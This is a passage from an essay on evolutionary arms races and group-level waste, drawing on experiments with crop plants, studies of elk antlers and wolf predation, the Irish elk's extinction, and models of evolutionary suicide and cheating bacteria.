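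The treatment also changed the plants' stem thickness, which suggests that a plant gives up some stability when it grows taller. A follow-up, *Not only light quality but also mechanical stimuli* (Nagashima, 2012), moved plants up or down by 10 centimetres and staked some of them against the wind. Both the light from neighbours and the movement of the stem affected how long the stem grew. A plant that sticks out above the others is more exposed to wind, and once nothing shades it, more height brings it little more light.

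These experiments are evidence against the idea that each plant grows as tall as it can. Within one season, lambsquarters stays level with its neighbors rather than outgrowing them. But this alone doesn't keep a stand short, because plants can match each other at any height. Crowding makes them all stretch together, and over many generations selection can change how strongly they stretch. The race that Dawkins describes happens over those generations, and Nagashima and Hikosaka did not test it.

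Some plants also adjust their growth to the kind of competitors they have. *Decision-making in plants under competition* describes an experiment with creeping cinquefoil, which normally spreads along the ground. Filters of different heights and densities simulated neighbouring plants. The cinquefoil grew most upright when the filters were short and dense, because that is when growing upwards is most likely to get it out of the shade.

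### Roots in shared soil

Root competition allows a cleaner test of whether competitors lose as a group, because a wall in a pot can stop it without changing the amount of soil per plant. In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001) grew soybeans in a greenhouse, either as "owners" that each had their own compartment of soil or as "sharers" that grew in pairs, each pair with twice the space and nutrients of an owner.

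Sharers grew 85% more root than owners, but total plant mass was about the same, so the extra root meant less growth elsewhere in the plant. The table shows what happened to the seeds. Its last row is the product of the three averages above it.

| | Owners | Sharers |
|---|---|---|
| **Pods per plant** | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| **Seeds per pod** | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| **Weight of a seed** | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
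| **Seed per plant** | 3.3 g | 2.6 g |

Owners therefore produced 30% more seed from the same amount of soil. O'Brien (2009), who worked on the soybean study, estimates that sharing usually reduces seed yield by 20% to 30% in crops such as soybeans and peas.

Critics doubted that competition caused the difference. On average, each sharer had as much soil as an owner, but its roots could reach twice that amount, and plants may grow more root simply because they have more room. Weighing each pair's tangled roots together, as Gersani and colleagues did, can also mislead if one plant is much larger than the other.

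*Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* suggests that the small compartments may have held the owners back. Roots release substances that slow root growth, especially in a confined space. But when the soil contained activated carbon, which soaks up such substances, plants in divided pots still did better than plants that grew with a competitor. The study suggests that sharers place their roots inefficiently, which would mean that sharing is still wasteful, but for a different reason.

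Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of space with a design described in Botany One's *Two plants in a pot, intraspecific root competition in soybean and sunflower* (2021). They grew two plants in one pot with either a plastic film or a nylon mesh between the roots. Each plant had the same volume of soil with either divider, but the mesh let water, nutrients and chemical signals through. Soybeans grew no more root with the mesh than with the film, which seems to contradict the earlier result.

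*Root tragedy of the commons* (Cabal 2022) argues that the two experiments tested different things. Nutrients cross a mesh only if one side has less of them than the other. Two similar plants use up the nutrients in their soil at the same rate, so almost nothing crosses and neither plant takes nutrients from the other. The mesh experiment therefore shows that soybeans don't respond to the mere presence of a neighbour, but it can't show what they do when a neighbour is using up their nutrients.

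Cabal also defends the original design against the objection about space, using a model much like the equation for roots and stems in the last section. With one plant per pot, each plant does best by growing 2.62 units of root. If two plants share two pots, each grows 3.02 units, half in each pot. Each pot then holds 3.02 units in all, 15% more than is best for the pair, even though each plant's 1.51 units per pot looks like restraint. If ten plants share ten pots, the excess is 30%. These figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration, so they don't predict how much root a real soybean should grow.

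On this view, a plant can get into a wasteful race with its rivals without detecting them. It grows more root wherever the root brings in more than it uses, and a rival's roots change where that is. Cabal proposes testing this by growing plants alone while nutrients drain from the soil as fast as a neighbour would remove them. If the explanation is right, these plants should also grow too much root.

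Cabal's defence seems persuasive about space, but it assumes that a plant on its own grows the best amount of root. If soybeans inherited a tendency to grow too much root from ancestors that always had competitors, even the owners grew more than they needed, and the experiment understates the loss. Tree trunks are probably more like this inherited excess, as Simler's wax palms suggest.

### Tobacco that barely responds to crowding

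The soybean experiment used walls to stop plants competing. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Leicester instead changed how tobacco plants respond to one another. They gave the tobacco an oat gene for phytochrome A, a pigment that ordinarily breaks down in plants grown in light. In moderate amounts, phytochrome A counteracts the pigment that makes crowded plants stretch.

Robson and colleagues published the results in 1996, and the University of Leicester's patent, *Modification of crop plant architecture to enhance yield by causing proximity-conditional dwarfing*, describes the field trial in detail. The researchers planted ordinary tobacco and two engineered lines in separate plots at five spacings, from 20 to 100 centimetres, and harvested them after nine weeks. At the widest spacing, all three were the same height. As the spacing narrowed, ordinary plants grew taller and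 put more of their growth into stems, while the engineered plants became much shorter than the ordinary ones.

At high density, total plant weight did not differ significantly between the ordinary plants and the two engineered lines. But the share of that weight in leaves, the part of tobacco that farmers sell, was 15% higher in one engineered line and 20% higher in the other. If leaves made up 50% of an ordinary plant's weight, for instance, a 20% higher share would be 60%. As in the two-tree game, the ordinary plants' longer stems had not made the stand as a whole grow more.

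This is some of the most direct evidence that a race for height is wasteful, because the compared plants differed mainly in how they responded to neighbours. Its main limitation is that the researchers weighed leaves, not seeds, so the trial measured a gain to farmers rather than to the plants' reproduction. The engineered lines also grew in separate plots, and Schmitt and Dudley's evidence suggests that a single engineered plant would have done badly in a crowd of ordinary ones.

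Shade avoidance also gives a plant that has fallen slightly behind a chance to catch up by stretching, a benefit the trial did not measure. In the 1990s, Ballaré and colleagues found that in crowded stands of plants engineered to respond weakly to far-red light, larger plants quickly suppressed their smaller neighbours, and the stand became very uneven.

Burbano-Erazo, Francesca and colleagues (2025), in *A shade-hyposensitive tomato line shows altered auxin homeostasis and higher fruit yield*, tested a tomato line that stretches less than its parent variety. They grew both in fields in Italy and Spain at three and six plants per square metre, and the line that stretches less yielded more fruit than its parent at the higher density. It carries a piece of chromosome from a wild relative, which may affect yield in other ways too. Burbano-Erazo and colleagues also warn against assuming that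 crops always benefit from a weaker response to crowding. In their growth chamber, a dwarf tomato variety yielded more fruit when they added far-red light, which signals crowding, to ordinary white light, but no neighbours were shading those plants.

### Shorter wheat and rice

Farmers already grow large areas of crops that compete less for height. From the 1960s, semi-dwarf varieties of wheat and rice, which carry genes that shorten the stem, spread across much of the world in the Green Revolution. In 1968 the agronomist S. K. De Datta reported that IR8, a semi-dwarf rice, yielded about 5 tonnes per hectare without fertiliser and almost 10 under the best conditions.

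Not all of this was due to reduced competition. Fertiliser and good growing conditions could roughly double the yield of the same variety, as the figures for IR8 show. Short stems are also less likely to fall over. Fertiliser makes traditional cereals grow taller and carry heavier heads of grain, until wind or rain flattens them and ruins much of the crop. A short variety could therefore outyield a tall one even if the tall plants wasted nothing on competing.

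In a Cambridge experiment published in 1980, R. B. Austin and colleagues removed both of these advantages by growing old and modern British winter wheats side by side, with nets to hold up the stems and fungicides to control disease. The best modern wheats yielded about 40% more grain than the oldest variety. Total growth above ground was much the same, but modern plants put more of it into grain and less into stems and leaves. Shorter stems explain only part of the 40%, because decades of breeding had changed more than height.

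The effects of fertiliser and reduced competition also can't simply be added together. Montazeaud, Roumet and colleagues (2025), in *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat*, explain that cereals compete mainly for light when farmers sow densely, fertilise heavily and keep weeds down. Dwarfing genes are most useful in those fields. In poorer soil, plants compete more for water and nutrients, and shorter stems do nothing to stop roots competing.

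A field can produce more grain if its plants tolerate crowding. According to *Exploring the trade-off between individual fitness and community performance* (Golan and Schnurbusch, 2022), maize growers increased planting density from about 30,000 plants per hectare to about 80,000. If each plant still yielded as much as before, a field would produce 2.7 times as much grain. Golan and Schnurbusch think breeders favoured weaker competitors, probably without intending to.

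Maize breeding also shrank the tassel, which produces pollen at the top of the plant. The tassel resembles antlers more than a trunk, because a plant with a larger one can father more of its neighbours' seeds. A field needs far less pollen than its plants produce, and large tassels shade the leaves below. *Does a tragedy of the commons due to individual competition* (Yang, Li and Xiong, 2023) lists smaller tassels among the changes that raised yields.

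### The best plant and the best field

In *Looking in the wrong direction for higher yielding crop genotypes*, Weiner (2019) argues that these cases share an explanation. Natural selection has been improving basic processes such as photosynthesis for millions of years, so breeders are unlikely to improve them much further. But selection has never favoured a plant for leaving more to its neighbours, and Weiner thinks most gains in yield have come from making individual plants less fit.

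Weiner and colleagues tested part of this in 2017 with 35 varieties of spring wheat. They grew the varieties mixed together to see which competed best, then grew each in a stand of its own to measure its yield. Varieties of intermediate competitive ability yielded the most, on average 35% more than the strongest competitors. A breeder who saved seed from the most successful plants in the mixed field would therefore lose about a quarter of the possible yield.

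The weakest competitors also yielded less than those in the middle, so the trial doesn't support breeding plants that hardly compete. A wheat plant needs some stem and root to use the light and soil it has. The 35 varieties differed in many traits, so the trial can't show how much of the 35% came from competition.

In 1968, Peter Jennings and Jose de Jesus found a starker pattern in rice. When they grew several varieties together, tall, leafy ones that yielded poorly on their own crowded out short ones that yielded well. A farmer who sowed such a mixture and kept some of the harvest for seed would soon have a field of the lowest-yielding varieties.

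Montazeaud and colleagues looked for a similar race among the roots of young wheat. They grew 36 varieties of durum wheat separately and in 54 random pairs, using 540 transparent tubes with six seedlings each. Half of the tubes had plenty of water and nutrients, and the rest stopped receiving them after four days. If being paired with another variety made no difference, three plants of a variety in a mixed tube would weigh half as much as six in an unmixed tube.

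In the dry tubes, mixtures weighed less than this on average. Montazeaud and colleagues attribute this to reduced competition. In their interpretation, varieties with large root systems competed hard against copies of themselves and built up less mass when grown with weaker partners. That is plausible, but the seedlings were only three weeks old and produced no grain, so the experiment can't show that the extra mass would have been wasted. In other studies, mixtures of crop varieties yielded 2% to 5% more than their components did alone, though some of that gain may come from mixing slowing the spread of disease.

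A breeder can produce a short crop where natural selection would not, because a breeder can choose by the yield of a whole stand. The two-tree game shows what difference this makes. Let *r* be the probability that a plant is certain to have a neighbour of its own type. Short plants then get five units each and tall plants get two, so tallness loses three. Otherwise the neighbour is a plant picked at random, and tallness gains two units whether that neighbour is short or tall. On average, the advantage of being tall is

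2(1 − *r*) − 3*r* = 2 − 5*r*

Tall plants therefore spread if *r* is below 0.4, and short plants spread if it is higher. In a well-mixed forest *r* is close to zero. A breeder who sows each variety in its own plot raises *r* to one, and the short variety wins by three units.

The breeder then sows the winning seed across other fields. Wild plants may also grow among relatives, because many seeds fall close to the parent, but those relatives compete with each other for the same ground. A stand that does well there can't easily spread beyond it, which may cancel most of the benefit of growing among relatives.

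Selection between groups also occurs in the wild. Donohue (2004) concludes that experiments designed to measure it can detect it in natural plant populations, and expects it to be strongest at high density, where neighbours affect each other most. But it has not been strong enough to keep forest trees short. Even in a field, the farmer has to keep out taller weeds, which would grow above a short crop just as a tall mutant would. A regulator that tried to do a breeder's job among firms would also have to deal with newcomers.

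## What antlers cost and what else they do

Frank's claim that bull elk would be better off with antlers half the size depends on indirect evidence. Researchers can shorten every plant in a plot and weigh the harvest, but they can't easily give every bull in a wild herd smaller antlers. Instead, biologists have estimated what bulls need to grow antlers and how many calves antlers help them sire, and have observed which bulls wolves kill.

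### A new set every year

Antlers are bone that a deer sheds and regrows every year, whereas sheep and antelope keep their horns for life. Only males have antlers, except in caribou (also called reindeer). Bull elk in northern Yellowstone begin shedding theirs in March, and the last bulls do so two or three months later. Each bull immediately starts growing a new set, finishes it before the autumn rut, when bulls fight over cows, and then carries it for at least five more months.

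Minerals, mainly calcium and phosphorus, make up about 55% of an antler's dry weight. At the height of summer a deer can't get enough of either from its food, so it draws on its skeleton and replaces the minerals later. *Antler growth and extinction of Irish elk* (Moen, Pastor and Cohen, 1999) estimates these mineral demands with a computer model that tracks an animal's energy and minerals day by day. It compares moose, the largest living deer, with Irish elk, an extinct deer with the largest antlers of any known species. Both animals in the model grow from 460 to 600 kilograms over the summer.

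| | Moose | Irish elk |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight of antlers** | 30 kg | 40 kg |
| **Calcium in antlers** | 5.7 kg | 7.6 kg |
| **Phosphorus in antlers** | 2.8 kg | 3.8 kg |
| **Energy for antlers, compared with energy for new fat and muscle** | about 50% | about 75% |
| **Skeleton's spare phosphorus in use at the peak** | 51% | 85% |

In the model, an animal can withdraw a fifth of its skeleton's minerals, and "spare" refers to that fifth. By the end of the summer the moose has almost refilled its stores, but the Irish elk still lacks 20% to 25% of its spare phosphorus when the fighting begins. Moen and colleagues cite a suggestion that thinned bones partly explain why so many bull moose have broken ribs and shoulder blades.

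Growing antlers of a given size takes the same resources whatever other males carry, and a 40-kilogram set takes 7.6 kilograms of calcium. Antlers also use energy that could have gone into the body. On a fixed amount of food, the simulated animals with heavier antlers ended the summer lighter and with more depleted skeletons. Since heavier stags win more fights, a male loses part of what he gains from larger antlers by having a smaller body.

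The figures come from a simulation with some settings that are educated guesses. Moen and colleagues had no measurements of how efficiently a deer turns energy into antler, so they assumed 25%. The guess matters little for antler size, since raising the efficiency from 20% to 45% increased the maximum antler weight by only about 2 kilograms.

### What large antlers win

The best evidence on matings comes from red deer on the Scottish island of Rum. Red deer are so similar to elk that biologists still debate whether the two are separate species. According to the Isle of Rum Red Deer Project's *Evolution and Genetics*, most males there father no calves, while a few father dozens. A female over three or four years old has one calf in about 75% of years.

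Ten such females therefore have seven or eight calves a year between them, however large the males' antlers are, so a stag that fathers more calves leaves fewer for the others. This supports Frank's claim that one male's gains from antlers come at the expense of the rest. Comparisons between species also support this claim. Tsuboi, Kopperud and colleagues (2024), in *Antler Allometry, the Irish Elk and Gould Revisited*, cite several studies that attribute larger antlers to more intense competition for mates.

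How much a stag gains from larger antlers is less clear. Kruuk, Slate and colleagues (2002), in *Antler Size in Red Deer*, found that stags on Rum with large antlers fathered more calves over their lives, even after allowing for body size. They put the selection gradient at 0.44, which means a stag whose antlers are one standard deviation larger than average can expect about 44% more offspring than average. They also found that antler weight has a heritability of 0.33, so genes account for about a third of the variation between stags.

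A trait that is both inherited and favoured by selection should increase. The simplest prediction, heritability multiplied by the strength of selection, is about 0.15 standard deviations per generation. Females pass on genes for antlers but don't grow antlers, so the expected increase is half that, about 0.07. Yet Kruuk and colleagues found no evolutionary response in nearly 30 years.

An increase that small would be easy to miss over a few generations. More tellingly, they found no evidence that stags with genes for larger antlers had more offspring. They suggest that food explains the pattern, since a well-fed stag both grows large antlers and wins fights. If so, much of the 44% comes from eating well, and a stag that inherited larger antlers without the extra food would gain less.

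Antlers may still be useful in fights despite this result. At an evolutionarily stable size, slightly larger antlers bring no net gain, so if the race on Rum had already stopped, we would expect no link between genes for larger antlers and number of offspring. The stable size could still be well above what would be best for the stags as a group. Rum's deer have lived without wolves for centuries, so we can't learn from them how wolves affect the stable size.

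### Wolves and bulls without antlers

In March 2005 the biologists Matt Metz and Dan Stahler hiked to a bull elk that a wolf pack had killed in Yellowstone and found that it had already shed its antlers. Metz recalls in *Wolves, bull elk, and the cost of shedding antlers* (Springer Nature Research Communities) that this surprised them, because they had not yet seen a live bull without antlers that year.

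Metz and colleagues then tested whether wolves prefer bulls that have shed their antlers. Their records from northern Yellowstone for 2004 to 2016 included 55 observations of wolves meeting adult bulls in March that noted whether the bulls had antlers. Wolves sometimes approach elk, watch them and leave, so the researchers compared how often a meeting turned into an attack. In the 37 meetings with groups of two or more bulls, the odds of an attack were 9.7 times as high if at least one bull had shed. When wolves attacked a mixed group, they tended to target a bull without antlers.

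An odds ratio of 9.7 compares odds, so it doesn't make an attack 9.7 times as probable. If wolves attacked 30% of the groups in which every bull had antlers, for example, they would have attacked about 81% of the others. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 85% confidence interval from 2.2 to 60.3, and 41 of the 55 observations came from a single pack. With lone bulls included, the ratio falls to 3.6, apparently because wolves usually attacked lone bulls whether or not they had antlers.

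A larger dataset supports the result. The researchers compared 216 bulls that wolves had killed in March with 460 sightings of living bulls. Antlerless bulls were more common among the dead than among the living, both early in the month, when few had shed, and later, when more had. The sightings came from one small area and only four of the years, but other surveys suggest that the proportion of bulls without antlers varies little across northern Yellowstone.

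Wolves and other predators that chase their prey usually catch animals in poor condition. To see whether the antlerless bulls were weaker, Metz and colleagues measured the fat in the thigh-bone marrow of 139 of the dead bulls aged five or older. Bulls with more fat were more likely to have shed their antlers, with the odds roughly doubling for each 20% increase in marrow fat. Part of this difference could arise because the sample included only dead bulls. If antlers deter wolves, the antlered bulls that wolves kill will tend to be weak. Either way, poor condition does not explain why the antlerless bulls died.

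A bull in good condition takes the risk of shedding early because it then starts growing new antlers early, and studies of red deer show that early starters grow larger antlers for the next rut. None of the killed bulls under five years old had shed. Bulls that young seldom win cows, so they have little to gain from an early start.

Metz and colleagues think wolves also explain why elk keep their antlers for so long. Elk and moose rut at the same time, but elk keep their antlers about three months longer. Moose are large enough to deter wolves without antlers, and caribou and smaller deer mostly run away, but bull elk often stand and fight. These differences fit the idea that antlers are weapons against wolves, but five North American species are too few to rule out other explanations.

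### What the wolf study leaves open

Frank may be right that dense woodland can trap a fleeing bull, but in the Yellowstone data bulls were safer with antlers than without them. This seriously weakens the claim that antlers make elk easy prey for wolves.

It is less of a problem for the claim that antlers are larger than is good for the bulls, because the study compares bulls with antlers to bulls without any, while Frank proposes halving them. If wolves are as wary of antlers two feet across as of antlers four feet across, halving them would save minerals and energy without making the bulls more vulnerable. But the protection might instead increase with every inch. The study also covers only March, when many bulls are thin and snow may still be deep, not autumn or early winter, when every adult bull has antlers.

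It also doesn't show that antlers save bulls as a group. Suppose wolves kill ten of a herd's hundred bulls each March, always choosing those without antlers. If ten bulls have shed, those ten die. If all hundred keep their antlers until April, the wolves might still kill ten, perhaps the oldest or the thinnest. Antlers would then protect a bull only by making another bull the easier target, and the protection would be positional, like the matings. But if wolves that met only antlered bulls gave up or hunted something else, fewer bulls would die. Wolves did attack all-antlered groups less often, which suggests some protection for bulls as a group, but nobody knows how many of those wolves went on to another group of bulls.

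The study also reveals a race over when to shed antlers, which Frank does not mention. A bull that sheds in early March gets ahead of its rivals only if they shed later. If every bull waited a month, they would all start growing their next set at the same time, and none would face wolves without antlers in March. The waste in this race therefore comes from shedding too soon rather than from carrying antlers.

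Wolves in northern Yellowstone kill adult bulls at a higher rate than cows in winter. This seems to support Frank, though the difference could be explained just by the exhausted, starved and injured state in which many bulls come out of the rut. Halving the size of their antlers would not necessarily help, because they would still spend the autumn fighting.

### The Irish elk

The Irish elk, *Megaloceros giganteus*, is the most famous example of an animal harmed by its own antlers. This giant deer lived across much of Europe and northern Asia. It stood more than 2.1 metres at the shoulder and had antlers up to about 3.6 metres across, according to Perkins's *Irish elk survived after ice age ended*. People had forgotten the animal until peasants digging for peat found its remains in the late 1500s and early 1600s. Charles II of England had a set of its antlers on the walls of Hampton Court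 Palace, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

Some early evolutionists believed that species could follow a built-in trend in one direction even when it harmed them, an idea called orthogenesis. Their standard example was the Irish elk, a deer whose antlers, they believed, kept getting larger until they drove it extinct. In the 1930s and 1950s Julian Huxley and George Gaylord Simpson rejected such trends. They argued that selection for larger bodies could have produced the enormous antlers as a side effect, because antler size rises faster than body size among deer.

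Stephen Jay Gould discovered that this explanation wasn't based on any measurements of the animal. He spent most of 1971 taking measurements with a yardstick in Dublin's Natural History Museum, as The Irish Times' *The giant elk mystery* recounts. In 1974 he reported that the antlers were about as long as expected for a deer of that size. On this view, the moose is unusual because its antlers are small for its size.

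Tsuboi and colleagues repeated the comparison with better data. They photographed 568 museum specimens of 57 species and subspecies from many angles and calculated antler volume from three-dimensional images. The average Irish elk had 25.5 litres of antler, more than twice as much as any other species. Across the deer family, antler volume rises roughly as the sixth power of skull length. A deer with a skull 10% longer therefore has about 76% more antler, but its body is only about 33% larger if it keeps the same shape. The trend predicts 25.3 litres for the Irish elk, almost exactly the measured average.

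Gould, however, had compared the Irish elk only with its closer relatives, the "true deer". Within that group, the new data predict an antler volume of 17.5 litres, so the Irish elk had almost 50% more antler than expected. Tsuboi and colleagues see no clear biological reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

They do reject the idea that a large body forced the Irish elk to have huge antlers. Among adults of the same species, larger animals don't reliably have larger antlers, and some species are far from the trend. European moose antlers have half the volume predicted from body size, or less. The Irish elk could probably have evolved smaller antlers if large ones had been a serious handicap.

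Even if a species' antlers match the trend, they may not be good for the species. In 1980 Tim Clutton-Brock and colleagues suggested that larger deer species have disproportionately large antlers because their males compete harder for mates. If so, a race between males produced the whole trend, and a species that matches it is just as wasteful as its relatives.

Moen and colleagues explain more specifically how antlers could have contributed to the extinction. About 11,000 years ago a sudden cold period, the Younger Dryas, replaced Ireland's shrub willows and grasses with sparser tundra plants. Even before that, a male that ate 5% of each year's new growth would have needed about 56 hectares just for the phosphorus in its antlers. In the model, reducing the antlers from 40 to 30 kilograms relieved the skeleton more than a richer diet, denser bones or a larger body did. But females or rival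 males still favoured large antlers, and Moen and colleagues suggest that the antlers could not evolve to be smaller fast enough.

The argument is plausible for Ireland, but fossils from the cold period have smaller bones and antlers than earlier ones, so antlers did shrink when food was short. A shortage of healthy males also matters less than a shortage of females if, as on Rum, a few males can father dozens of calves. Moen and colleagues proposed checking museum skeletons for signs of lasting bone loss, which would be better evidence than a simulation.

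The dates are a larger problem. Moen and colleagues put the extinction at about 10,600 years ago, but the species survived longer elsewhere. The Natural History Museum describes a partial skeleton from peat outside Ireland that is only 8,000 years old. The last Irish elk in Russia disappeared at about that time, as a warming climate turned half-open country into dense forest. The cold therefore can't explain the species' extinction, though it probably explains its disappearance from Ireland.

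Baisas notes in *Ireland was once home to deer with massive 12-foot antlers* that antlers may have been awkward in the new forests, but the deer also lost the grassland where they fed. Neolithic people were spreading through the same regions, and the palaeontologist Adrian Lister told Smithsonian Magazine that hunting may have finished off populations that were already doomed, though this is unproven.

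Genetic evidence suggests that the decline began much earlier. *Evolutionary history and genomic vulnerability of the extinct giant deer Megaloceros giganteus* (2026) presents the first nuclear genomes of the species, from nine animals in Germany about 40,000 years ago and in Ireland about 11,000 years ago. They indicate a long fall in the breeding population, very low genetic diversity and many harmful mutations. None of this connects the decline to antlers, and Tsuboi and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that antlers contributed to the extinction. The Irish elk is therefore a poor example of a species driven extinct by competition among its own members.

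### A large weapon that costs little

Some animal weapons burden their owners much less than their appearance suggests. Males of the Asian rhinoceros beetle *Trypoxylus dichotomus* have a forked horn on the head that can be two-thirds as long as the rest of the body. They use it like a pitchfork to pry rivals off the trees where females come to feed on sap, and males with longer horns win more fights.

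McCullough and Emlen (2013), in *Evaluating the costs of a sexually selected weapon*, looked for four kinds of harm from beetles' horns. They had already found that horns do not impair flight. Even in the largest males, flying with a horn takes only 3% more force than flying without one, according to American Scientist's *The Beetle Breaking Point*. They then measured whether males with long horns for their weight had smaller wings, eyes, forelegs or genitals. Their eyes were no different, and their wings, forelegs and genitals were larger. Three tests of the immune system also showed no harm once they allowed for body size. They also marked 186 beetles in Taiwan and searched for them on 58 nights of one breeding season. Males with long horns survived as well as the others.

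These comparisons could miss a real disadvantage of long horns. As with the stags on Rum, a male that fed well as a larva may grow both a long horn and large wings. The laboratory beetles may also have developed in fairly easy conditions, and nobody varied their larval diet. In some related species with even longer horns, males with long horns do have smaller wings. Still, the survival result came from wild beetles, and McCullough and Emlen found no sign that the horns were a burden.

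If horns burden a male so little, something else must stop them from growing longer. McCullough and Emlen suggest that a longer horn might break more easily. A weak male does not grow a huge horn as a bluff, they explain, because rivals test horns by fighting and he would soon lose to a stronger male.

The beetles show that a contest for rank is not always wasteful. If a tall trunk in the two-tree game used a tenth of a unit instead of three, both trees would still grow tall and the extra height would still cancel out, but each tree would end with 4.9 units instead of five. We can therefore infer very little from the size of a weapon about how much its owners lose by competing.

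### How far antlers are wasteful

Antlers are a far greater burden than beetle horns, but they also have a use besides winning mates. That use makes it harder to say how large antlers should be, though it doesn't by itself make their present size best for bulls.

Suppose one more kilogram of antler would leave a bull with less fat and weaker bones, reducing its lifetime number of calves by 0.05. The same kilogram would add 0.02 calves by deterring wolves and 0.04 by taking matings from other bulls. The bull would gain 0.01 calves overall, so selection would favour the extra weight. But if every bull grew it, the gains from matings would cancel out and each would be left 0.03 calves worse off. Antlers can therefore be useful against wolves and still be larger than is best for the bulls as a group.

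If deterring wolves were instead worth 0.06 calves, the extra kilogram would benefit the bulls even if all of them grew it, and Frank's proposal to halve their antlers would harm them. If the protection only diverted wolves to other bulls, it would cancel out as the matings do, and the loss would be the full 0.05. Nobody has measured these quantities in elk, so it is reasonable to think that antlers are larger than is best for bulls, but not to assume that half the size would be better.

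Tree trunks and crop stems are safer examples of waste, because researchers have compared whole stands of plants that compete more for height with stands that compete less. The elk help to explain a different case, in which a firm adopts AI to take customers from its rivals and finds that the software also catches fraud. Once every firm had the software, the gain in customers could vanish while the protection against fraud remained, unless the fraudsters moved on to whichever firm had the weakest defences.

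## Whether selection without restraint ends in ruin

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane considered what might happen if trees kept competing for height. Taller trees put more of their energy into wood and less into seeds, and they may take longer to mature. According to *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004), Haldane was the first to explain that this could lead to extinction. Such races need not be fatal, since forests still exist and the Irish elk probably did not die out because of its antlers. But competition among their own members has driven a few laboratory populations to extinction, and theory suggests when this could happen elsewhere.

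### Component and collapsing tragedies

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who share a pasture. Each keeps all the profit from an extra cow, while everyone shares the loss of grass, so they add cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. Biologists now use the phrase for many kinds of competition that leave a group worse off. In *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) classify these by severity. In a component tragedy, competition lowers the group's average payoff but does not destroy the group. In a collapsing tragedy, competition escalates until the shared resource is gone, and possibly the population too.

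The same trait can lead to either outcome. In *Melipona* bees, more females become queens than is best for the colony, but enough become workers to keep it going. If they all became queens, the colony would break down.

Rankin, Bargum and Kokko list 27 situations to which biologists had applied the idea. In 13 of them, something prevents the loss altogether. Twelve are component tragedies, including competition between plants for light. Only two end in collapse. One involves microbes, and the other is a theoretical prediction about fish in which selection favours large males even though they are less fertile.

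These numbers don't show how rare collapse is, because a population that has collapsed is no longer there to study. Suppose equal numbers of populations enter each kind of race, but those in component tragedies last a million years and those heading for collapse last a thousand. At any time, a biologist would find 1,000 populations in component tragedies for every one heading for collapse. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko think working out the true proportions may be the hardest problem in the field.

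However, we have good reason to expect trees to avoid collapse, because competing for light doesn't use it up. Suppose a tree in the two-tree game needs three units to replace itself. Two tall neighbours have only two units each, so the forest starts to thin out. But a tall tree that has lost its neighbour keeps seven units. Once one tree in five stands alone, the average is back to three units and the forest stops shrinking.

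A race is more dangerous if it damages something that the competitors need and that doesn't recover as their numbers fall. For firms, it therefore matters whether delegating to AI only moves customers between firms or also reduces what customers can spend, as it does in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model.

### How a population can evolve to extinction

*Evolutionary suicide* (2005) reviews models in which a healthy population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to survive. The traits responsible spread because they benefit the individuals that have them. Most explanations of extinction instead involve an environment that changes faster than a species can adapt.

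In 1994 Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams modelled animals that compete with one another and differ in body size. Larger animals suffer less from competition, but the environment can support fewer of them. Let *K*(*x*) be the number of animals of size *x* that it can support. When a population has reached that number, a mutant of size *y* spreads if

*A* · *K*(*x*) < *K*(*y*)

Here *A* is the harm each rival does to the mutant, relative to the harm rivals do to each other. It is below 1 if the mutant is larger.

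Suppose the environment can support 1,000 animals, each step up in size reduces this number by 10%, and *A* is 0.8 for a mutant one step larger than the rest. The 1,000 rivals then harm the mutant only as much as 800 animals of its own size would. The environment can support 900 animals of that size, so the mutant spreads. Once every animal is that large, none has an advantage and the population falls to 900. A mutant one step larger again then spreads for the same reason. After 22 steps fewer than 100 animals remain, and after 44 steps fewer than ten.

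In these equations the population never quite reaches zero. It dies out when a harsh winter or a run of accidents kills the last few animals, so Dieckmann and Ferrière call the process "evolutionary deterioration". They reserve "evolutionary suicide" for cases in which selection pushes a population past a threshold where it can't survive even without bad luck.

Difficulty in finding a mate can create such a threshold, as in a model that Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen published in 2001. Here is a simplified version. Suppose *N* animals live in each square kilometre and each finds a mate with probability *N*/(1 + *N*). An animal that finds one has *b* offspring a year. The yearly death rate is 1, plus 0.01 for every animal in the square kilometre. The population is stable when births equal deaths:

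*b* · *N*/(1 + *N*) = 1 + 0.01*N*

Now suppose each step up in size lowers *b* by 0.02, but a smaller rival adds 0.008 to the larger animal's death rate instead of 0.01. The table shows the stable population as the animals get larger.

| | Smallest | | | | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Offspring per mated animal (*b*)** | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| **Animals per square kilometre** | 98 | 57 | 36 | 14 | 0 |

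When about 14 animals are left, a mutant one step larger has about 0.019 fewer offspring a year, but its death rate is 0.027 lower, so it still spreads. Once it has replaced the others, it loses this benefit because it has no smaller rivals. Deaths then exceed births at every density, and the population dies out.

If animals could always find mates, the race would stop at about ten animals per square kilometre, because with so few rivals, growing larger would no longer prevent enough deaths to make up for the lost offspring. Dieckmann and Ferrière prove a more general version of this result. If a population would shrink gradually to nothing as a trait changed, selection near the point of extinction moves the trait away from that point, so evolutionary suicide is possible only when the population would drop suddenly to nothing.

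They also simulated a sexual population in which ten genes influenced the trait, and it still went extinct. When the animals varied more, the population survived for a while close to extinction, because the deaths of the most extreme animals left more room for the rest.

These models show that selection can destroy a population, but not that it often does. Forests could have a threshold of this kind, because a tree too far from others of its species may receive little pollen, but that alone doesn't mean a race for height would make them cross it.

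### Bacteria that cheat

The best experimental case comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into tough spores, and the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutant strains, which biologists call cheaters, produce few or no spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal strains.

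In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheaters with normal cells and put them through repeated rounds of starvation and regrowth. Cheaters could spread until too few cooperating cells remained to make spores, and the population died out. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, report that cheaters have spread rapidly in repeated experiments and sometimes caused population crashes or extinction.

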